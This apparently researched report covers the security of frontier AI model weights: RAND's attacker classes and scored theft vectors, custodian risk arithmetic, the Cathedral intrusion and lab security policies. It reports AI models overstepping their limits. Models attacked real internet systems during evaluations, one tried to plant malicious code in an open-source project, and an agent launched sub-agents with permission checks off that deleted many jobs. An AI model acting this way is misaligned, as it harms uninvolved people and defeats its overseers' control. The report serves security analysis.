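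No outsider has repeated the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can now demand an external review of these reports, but had not done so when this one came out. But Anthropic chose to publish the numbers that make these criticisms possible, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Failures at outside evaluators

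Evaluators, the outside organizations that test what a model can do, often need it with its safeguards off. In the summer of 2026, models caused trouble on the real internet during such tests by taking actions that nobody had authorized, though no outsider had broken in.

Anthropic disclosed the first set of cases on 30 July. Its models had been taking cybersecurity tests in what was supposed to be a simulated environment, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had attacked real systems. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

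US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August about the incidents and found its reply inadequate. In a second letter, Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident dated from April and that Anthropic had missed it for about three months. As with the API key, the prompt to look came from outside the company. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

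His letter also named Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, and asked whether anyone there or at Anthropic had noticed unexpected network traffic. He also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. The question matters because each company could easily have assumed that the other was watching. In September, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a much larger search by Anthropic. The search found that models had reached the open internet in four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. That points to a fault in one partner's setup more than to carelessness among evaluators in general.

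The second set of cases came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. In the most serious case, a model picked the wrong target and tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project.

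When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet seen the transcripts and was still investigating. It nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, mainly because of these incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

Irregular's test environment had a connection that nobody intended. The institute allowed its connection deliberately, though it could not be sure that the models would keep to their assigned targets, and that choice may not have been a mistake. In both cases, a trusted partner with a legitimate reason to use the least restricted version of a model exposed people who had no part in the test. Checking the partner's identity and motives would not have prevented this. Anthropic says its production safeguards would have stopped the behaviour in the three incidents it disclosed in July,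 but the tests ran without those safeguards. Casar objected that no one outside the company could check this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

None of this shows that a partner could lose the weights. When a model uses tools during a test, its commands run on a separate machine that the evaluator has set up, while the weights stay in the memory of the machines that run the model. A model that gets out of the test machine can reach the internet from there, but to get its own weights it would still have to break into the machines that run it, much as a human attacker would.

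Whether a model could do that from inside Anthropic is a separate question, because models that work on the company's code and clusters start much closer to the weights than a model in an evaluator's test machine. Casar had asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach, but had not received an answer as of 2 September.

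## How could a state steal the weights, and what do partners add to the risk?

The people who got access to Mythos Preview in April could only use the running model. A foreign intelligence service would gain more from the weights, and it has methods that a few contractors lack, such as tapping cables, recruiting staff and entering buildings.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, has the most detailed public list of these methods. It describes 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. RAND also asked experts how likely different kinds of attacker were to succeed with each.

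### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the classes below can.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | One | Several weeks | $10,000 |
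| OC3 | Major criminal group, or an insider | Ten | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The OC3 figures describe the criminal group. An insider has far less money and skill, but starts with access to the company's systems.

The same state can mount attacks in either of the top two classes, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The risk to a model therefore depends partly on how badly a state wants it. A model that finds unknown flaws in other countries' software could plausibly be one of those targets, since it would help with many of the state's other operations.

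### What the attacks have in common

RAND groups the 38 vectors into nine categories. Four of them cover ordinary hacking:

- running harmful code by exploiting flaws in software
- using stolen or guessed logins
- breaking the system that checks logins
- going around that system, for example through a badly configured machine or a less protected copy of the file

Another category covers attacks specific to AI, including exploiting flaws in the software that trains and runs models and trying to copy a model from its answers. RAND also has a category for attacks on data and networks that are supposed to be out of reach. These include wiretaps, breaking into networks with no internet connection, and using side channels (clues that equipment gives off while it works, such as radio signals).

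The other three categories rely less on hacking the target directly. An attacker can physically enter a building, and RAND's list includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. The attacker can also tamper with something the company buys from a supplier. Finally, it can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

A real theft would probably combine several of these. A state might get in through a supplier's software, use a stolen login to move further, and then look for a machine that can read the weights. It would still have to move a file of perhaps several terabytes out of the building, which gives the defenders another chance to notice.

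### How likely the experts thought success was

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores that matter most for a shared model.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
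| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting in through a service or product the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through a vendor that has access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing or otherwise winning over staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
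| Using side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Across the full list, criminal groups and insiders score 5 on only two vectors, while a standard state operation scores 5 on nine and a top-priority one on 20. A company that closes off a few of these vectors therefore does little to stop a determined state, which can switch to another.

The scores are not chances of stealing the weights. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to them, even if several more steps remained. If a theft needed five separate steps and each had an 80% chance, the whole operation would work about one time in three. The experts also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. A developer or cloud company with better security should be harder to rob than the table suggests. (RAND's security levels describe how much better.)

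The evidence behind the scores is weak, as is inevitable for secret operations. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six who worked in government national security. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers had to judge where opinion was centred.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed more about what leading states can do, and about supply chain attacks, physical entry and human spying. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers and methods that matter most when a state targets a shared model.

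RAND thought its list could easily understate the threat, since states probably have methods that outside experts have never heard of. A state that already owns the tools can also reuse them cheaply. The scores mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. Protecting the weights is much harder if the government of the country where they are stored is willing to use its powers to take them.

### Which partners lead towards the weights

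Nearly all of Anthropic's partners only send requests to the model, so a state that breaks into a partner's systems can't copy the weights from there. But it may find answers from the model that the partner has saved, which could be more useful than the partner's account. For example, a bank or power company that uses Mythos to check its systems will have a list of serious flaws, some of them not yet fixed.

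RAND does list one way an attacker could reach the weights by sending the model a request. In prompt-triggered code execution, a specially written request makes the system running the model also run the attacker's code. The experts gave this a 3 for a lone professional and a 4 for criminal groups and states. Glasswing partners probably add little to this risk, because any paying customer has been able to send requests to the same weights through Fable since June.

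A thief with a stolen account could also use Mythos to look for flaws in a cloud company's software, which could help them steal the weights later.

Each custodian adds to the risk directly, because the developer normally keeps its own copy of the weights too and thieves get one more place to try. This is true even if the custodian is a large cloud company, which may well guard the file better than a young AI company does. RAND scores finding a less secure copy at 3 for a criminal group and 5 for a standard state operation.

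A recent attack shows how close an intruder can get to a host's model weights. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open AI models. In November, someone replaced one of its models with a version that had lost its safety refusals, and the replacement stayed in place for just over two days. When the company later tested the replacement on two capability benchmarks, it found no difference from the original. Both models were public, so there was nothing to steal. Someone who can change which weights a host loads may not be able to copy them, but probably has much of the access needed to do so.

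The risk an evaluator adds depends on what access the developer gives it. Many evaluators test the model through an API with its safeguards off, so a spy in their systems could use an unusually unrestricted model but wouldn't get the weights. An evaluator that receives the weights has a copy that a spy could steal. If an evaluator works inside the developer's network to study the model's internal activity, a spy could try to use the evaluator's connection to reach the weights.

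Suppliers usually have no reason to touch the weights, but an attacker can use them to get closer to the weights because their software runs inside the custodian's network or on its machines. The experts gave standard state operations a 5 both for attacks through services a company uses and for attacks through outside code in its programs.

Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, used an outside cloud provider for its research machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In October, criminals broke into the provider, reached Fireworks' development machines from there, and ran their own program on them. They took customer data, including datasets. The software company Notion then had to tell some of its customers that the Fireworks breaches had affected them. Nobody reported stolen weights, but attackers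 could reach a custodian of Mythos in a similar way, starting at a company that Anthropic has never dealt with.

### Adding up the risk across custodians

Suppose each of n custodians has a chance p of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep the weights safe that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

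Nobody knows the real value of p, so the percentages below only illustrate how the risk grows.

| Custodians | If p is 1% a year | If p is 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |

Anthropic and the three cloud companies would make four custodians, not counting any copy on a classified network. As long as the risks are small, doubling the number of custodians roughly doubles the chance of a loss. The risk also builds up over time. If each of the four has a 1% chance of losing the weights each year, the chance of at least one loss in three years is about 11%.

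Some custodians are safer than others. If three each have a 1% chance of losing the weights and a fourth has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one loses them is about 13%, and most of that comes from the fourth. A developer would do better to fix or drop its weakest custodian than to make small improvements at all of them.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because custodians buy some of the same processors, operating systems and security products. For example, if a flaw in one shared product has a 2% chance each year of exposing the weights at every custodian, and each custodian has a separate 1% chance of losing them, then one custodian alone has a yearly risk of about 3%, and four together have a risk of about 6%. Applying the simple formula to four custodians at 3% each would give about 11%.

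When custodians share software, each extra one therefore adds less risk than the formula implies, because part of that risk was already there with the first. The shared product is still very important, because fixing it would help all four custodians, whereas one that improved only its own systems would leave most of its risk in place.

The added risk also depends on how many operations an attacker can mount. A state with the resources for only one major operation will probably target the weakest custodian, so adding an equally secure one might not increase the risk from that state much. But a state that can mount 100 operations a year can try every custodian, and can use what it learned at the first against the second.

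### What the public record shows

The International AI Safety Report, an international expert review, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. The report's finding presumably excludes the Meta and Mistral leaks, in which someone who had received the file seems to have passed it on. RAND counts one of these as a clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and the other as arguably a second.

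People learned of both leaks because the leakers posted the files publicly. A spy would keep the theft secret, and the owner may not notice it because copying a file leaves the original in place. If the owner does notice, it or its government may prefer not to disclose the theft. RAND reports that most state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

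The lack of public reports of a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear about only one in five such thefts. Having heard of none, they should lower their estimate only to about 44%.

The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence about criminals than about states, because criminals would probably try to sell a stolen model or use it on a scale that people would notice. It is very weak evidence about Mythos in particular, because the model has existed for less than a year and states' interest in it has presumably grown since Anthropic announced what it could do.

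Other kinds of spying may already be happening. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, mentions that in October police arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. The accusation may be wrong, and a hidden microphone would record people's plans, not the weights. But eavesdropping is on RAND's list, and it could reveal who can reach the weights, which would help a thief.

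### The October break-in at Anthropic

Researchers who deliberately break into a company's systems can reveal weaknesses even when the company has no known breaches. In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body in the US government, had founded Cathedral earlier that year. The Washington Post first reported the story on 26 October.

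Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which allows outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the products or the flaws. Cathedral says the agents read salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and messages in which staff discussed the company's advanced models.

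Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent days attacking its own software directly, without success. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the part that worked. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the systems held basic user account records and business contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic turned off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair.

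The company says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the weights. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, as good practice requires. If so, the test did not show how far an attacker could have gone, because a spy would have kept going and would not have reported anything.

The two companies also disagree about how serious the break-in was, and each has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem,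 and said that many companies struggle with outside applications connected to their systems but that Anthropic could have done better.

The information Cathedral did reach would be useful to a state. With the names of partners' staff, the state could write convincing fake messages to them, and with salary details it could guess who might accept a bribe. The discussions of advanced models may be valuable in themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the work on weights, covers the theft of ideas about how to build models, which securing the weights does not prevent. It points out that some of these ideas can escape through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

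### How AI agents change the attackers

RAND defined its five classes in 2024 by counting people, months and dollars. AI agents now do some of the work those people did, so an attacker with a small team and budget can attempt operations that once needed more people and money. A later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), supports this by comparing AI agents with people at offensive hacking tasks.

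Criminals also attack suppliers to get at their customers' data. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes an attack on a software provider in which the intruders took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work. When labour is this cheap, attackers can profit from targeting small suppliers that were once not worth the trouble, including suppliers to companies that hold weights.

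Some of RAND's 2024 scores are probably out of date, because Mythos Preview has since found unknown flaws without human guidance. The experts gave a lone professional a 2 for finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, and an amateur a 1. They gave criminal groups a 2 and standard state operations a 4 for having many such flaws available at once. Anyone who can use a model like Mythos Preview with few restrictions now has some of the capability that used to set states apart.

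An attack may not need a person to choose the target. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reported that in July a model OpenAI was testing had on its own hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Agents can't give a criminal group a state's legal protection, its cable taps or its sources recruited over decades. Many of the tests in which agents look strong also leave out human defenders who notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include such defenders because simpler tests are now too easy for agents. Cathedral's agents did face a real company's defences, and Anthropic noticed some of their activity, but only after they were inside.

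Defenders have the same tools, and Glasswing exists to give them a head start. Whether the weights end up safer depends on how quickly custodians and their suppliers fix the flaws the models find. A large cloud company can probably repair its own software within days, but it may wait much longer for a small supplier's fix.

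## What do published security standards demand, and do the labs meet them?

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft sorts the defences against it into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written their own policies. According to press reports in December 2026, outside reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3, which should stop criminals but not a capable state.

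### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists (OC1) | Prompt software updates, malware filters, basic limits on who can open which files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone (OC2) | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, a second proof of identity at login, a security team |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Weights on a few closely monitored systems, interfaces that make copying hard, a programme for spotting disloyal staff |
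| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Confidential computing while the model runs, very few connections to outside networks, close checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Fully isolated networks for research on the weights, special hardware that releases answers but never weights, physical limits on outgoing data |

Each level builds on the ones below it. A company can have a few measures from a high level without reaching that level, because an attacker needs only one gap.

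RAND points out that people and programs use the weights all the time but seldom need to read the whole file freely, and the copy-resistant interfaces at SL3 depend on this. For example, an engineer checking how fast a model answers needs the timings, which an interface can supply without offering any way to copy the weights.

SL4 is a bigger step, because a state probably knows of an undisclosed flaw in whatever software the company runs. The defences have to hold even after the attacker gets in, so they rely more on hardware and isolation than on quick patching. At SL5 the attacker also has years to try to compromise suppliers and staff, and may start before the company has installed the machines.

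RAND's scale covers only theft of the weights, not misuse of legitimate APIs or theft of a model's design, training data or code. A company at SL5 could therefore still suffer something like the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April.

A lab could also lose a discovery that fits on a few pages, which would not be caught by limits on outgoing data designed to catch a file of several terabytes. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems.

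RAND wanted the levels to give companies and governments a common vocabulary, since companies keep the details of their defences secret. The experts it thanks by name include Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, and Anne Neuberger, then a US deputy national security adviser.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels. It activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed ASL-3 but could no longer rule it out.

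ASL-3 has a deployment half, which includes the blocking classifiers, and a security half, which protects the weights. Under the security half, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers are criminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as states that use novel chains of unknown software flaws.

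The standard covers monitoring, staffing, audits, access to the weights, and the software and suppliers involved in building a model. Anthropic expected that meeting it would require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The measures it gave as examples in 2025 were limits on outgoing data, formal control of changes to its systems, control over which software staff computers can run, and two-party authorization.

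Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse, but they cover different attackers. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but ASL-3 leaves out the more sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people are unlikely to run a state-level operation to steal the weights, so it made some sense to plan for thieves less capable than states. But Mythos's hacking skill is valuable to the states that ASL-3 leaves out, and no threshold in Anthropic's policy ties weight security to hacking skill.

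### The ten controls in the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is summarizes. It lists ten controls.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Cap how fast data can leave, so that a very large file takes a long time |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second person's consent before anyone gets access to the weights |
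| Binary allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run |
| Hardware security keys | Require a physical device at login, which a fake website cannot copy |
| Device authorization | Lets only approved computers connect |
| Cloud storage location restrictions | Limit where in the cloud people can store data |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes the most powerful cloud logins expire after an hour |
| Network segmentation | Divides the network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest |
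| Centralized monitoring | Collects records in one place and looks for unusual activity |
| Network source policies | Reject powerful commands from unapproved locations |

Four of the ten (the keys, the device checks, the hourly logins and the source policies) mainly make a stolen password less useful. They work well against criminals, who often start with a stolen login, but less well against a state that can exploit an unknown flaw and skip the login. That balance fits the attackers Anthropic says it planned for.

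Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version blacks out the caveats and doesn't show which six controls have them. This is reasonable, because a published weakness would help a thief. But outsiders can't tell whether a caveat is trivial or means that a control is missing from half the company's machines. If the six controls were chosen at random, the chance that neither the egress limits nor the two-party approval had a caveat would be about 13%.

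Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is relays from the August report. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, and so are the attackers who use them. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to copy through their answers.

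For that last reason, better protection against unauthorized use of a withheld model gives a determined attacker more reason to try to steal its weights. A company that improves only its account checks may therefore shift some of the risk to theft, which it cannot undo.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what protection its models should get, and the terms have loosened since 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, in force from 14 May 2025, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic also planned an ASL-4 standard that would have protected the weights of more dangerous models against states.

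Anthropic changed its approach on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked, fix the shortcomings and make the company more open about its decisions. It has since revised the policy four times, most recently on 8 July, without changing the basic structure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. Three of the policy's four danger thresholds involve theft of the weights.

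| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft would not make individuals or small teams significantly more dangerous |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
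| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Research into new forms of security, and complete records of critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The fourth threshold concerns sabotage by a model that has access to sensitive systems.

Only the middle column binds Anthropic unconditionally, and SL4 does not appear there. The company promises to follow some of the wider recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. In that roadmap, Anthropic puts security first among the areas where it says it must improve quickly and dramatically.

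Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses to build better defences while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. This argument is reasonable for pausing but weaker for weight security, because a developer that protects its own weights prevents a theft whatever its rivals do. The argument regains some force if a rival has an equally capable model and guards it badly, since a thief would steal that one instead.

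The recommended level of security also depends on politics. Anthropic would match it to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, enforced safety regime. If the United States and China both joined one, companies in the two countries would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists, so for now the recommendation has to account for attacks by the strongest states.

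It is a matter of judgement whether Anthropic's models have reached the two SL4 thresholds. In August the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models now reach the maximum scores on its best tests. It also rated the risk from new biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. If a model crossed either threshold, Anthropic would be recommending a level of security that it says no leading developer has.

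Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for the lowest threshold continuously, and it names central control of other companies' applications as one precaution. In October, Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic through such an application. The break-in suggests that this precaution was incomplete, but it does not prove that Anthropic missed the recommendation, because the agents did not reach the weights.

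Anthropic also wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for problems. An incident in the August report shows that it was still far from this goal. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

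Nobody was monitoring those agents, and staff discovered the deletion only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own work, but it has no record to check. The company has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the deletion. Its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines. That gap matters because a spy could copy a file without leaving anything missing for staff to notice.

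### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other developers make broadly similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found that every policy it examined includes a commitment to protect the weights against stronger attackers as models become more dangerous. The policies differ in which dangers trigger stronger protection, how much protection they call for, and how firm the commitment is.

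Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Google described these levels as the minimum for the whole field and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed.

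The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical, and does not use RAND's scale. A High model needs several layers of defence, tight access control, secure suppliers and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet defined the security needed for a model that could reach Critical, and would halt development until it had. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

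The three companies would therefore treat a model like Mythos differently. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Google has one, but it calls for SL2, which is meant to stop lone hackers and looks too low for a model that a state would want. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice, so Mythos Preview would qualify. It might count as Critical, since it found serious flaws in well-protected software without human guidance.

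In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

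These scores measure how complete and specific the documents are, not how hard it would be to break in, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so they can't show whether that revision improved or weakened it. The low ceiling of 52% suggests that the field had not written down much of what is standard in other dangerous industries.

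### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at SL3 or just below it. The Israeli news site ynet gives the same ratings in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) and says the companies can cope with routine attacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by states such as China.

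Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3, and that SL3 was far below what they would need against China. Neuberger, one of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their own warnings about AI, and wanted the government to require more of them.

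Anthropic disputed how the story characterized the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Anthropic has a point about access. Outside reviewers can interview people and study published controls and known incidents, but they can't test the company's security directly. They might miss a strong defence that the company keeps secret, or credit it with a control that works badly in practice, as happened with the blocking classifiers that Anthropic believed were running on its vendors' traffic. The lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low.

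The dispute is also narrow. Anthropic wrote in August that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and that neither it nor any other leading developer could stop states using novel attack chains. By its own account, then, it does not meet SL4. It may meet SL3 or fall slightly short, and falling short is quite plausible because Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it claims to protect against.

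Less is publicly known about OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by the newsletter author attacksurfaceai, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It adds that in 2023 a hacker reportedly stole private information about OpenAI's technology from the company's internal messaging system. That break-in is poor evidence about the security of the weights today, because it is old and involved a messaging system. The December rating for OpenAI therefore depends mostly on the newspaper's sources.

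Even an exact rating of the two developers would not cover the copies that cloud companies run, which could be better protected or worse.

### Is SL4 or SL5 worth the cost?

Many people who want stronger security would start with SL4, which is meant to stop the standard operations of leading states, because companies admit they cannot stop those now. SL5 is much harder. RAND wrote in 2024 that protecting future models would take investments well beyond what companies were on course to make, and that companies needed to start at once. Datacentres take years to plan and build, and shielding, isolation and trustworthy chips are hard to add once the machines are installed.

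Companies also need more detail than RAND gave them. A requirement for "special hardware that never releases the weights" isn't specific enough for an engineer to order the hardware or an auditor to check it. The SL5 Task Force has been drafting a usable standard, building on the security controls that the US standards agency NIST publishes for government systems. A written standard would let a company put the requirements into contracts with builders and chipmakers before construction starts, but it would not by itself show that the defences work against the best attackers.

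The main objection to going further is that it would slow the companies down, and ynet notes that stronger security could cost them dearly. Research would slow the most. A public API needs only a narrow way in and out, but researchers constantly run new code on the weights, change them and move them between machines. Experiments take longer if every new program needs a second person's approval or has to run on a network with no internet connection.

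Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months. If a company had an eight-month lead and stronger security slowed its research by 10%, it would lose roughly 1.2 months of that lead over a year.

A successful theft could wipe out all eight months at once. On those numbers, the stronger security is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points, because 15% of eight months is 1.2 months. A slowdown of 3% would lower that threshold to about 5 points. Nobody knows the true figures, and the calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, which would strengthen the case for more security. It also assumes that the thief has enough processors to use the model.

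A company that slows down for security bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the hospitals, banks and power grids that the thief attacks. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on security than the public would want. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require security, and a requirement on all companies would also ease Anthropic's worry about being the only one to fall behind.

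The other objection is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, will soon make the theft pointless. Some evidence supports this. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that security researchers think a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI can match the latest American models at finding security bugs. According to ai.rud.is, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, which makes it odd that only Mythos 5 is restricted.

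RAND accepts part of this reasoning, since it sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. But another company's model is a substitute only if it can do the same things. OODA Loop adds that Zhipu's model still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's in other tasks. Finding a bug is also only part of an attack, because someone still has to turn it into a working exploit, as Mythos Preview could.

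Stealing the weights also gives a spy a head start over open models. If open models catch up eight months after release and the spy steals the weights at two months, the spy has about six months with a model better than any that others can download. A spy who stays inside the company could keep that lead for longer by stealing the next model too.

Alex Stamos, who later reviewed Cathedral's findings, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have excellent models that they keep private. If so, China would gain less from a theft than the public comparisons suggest, though a theft would still help a country that has no such models.

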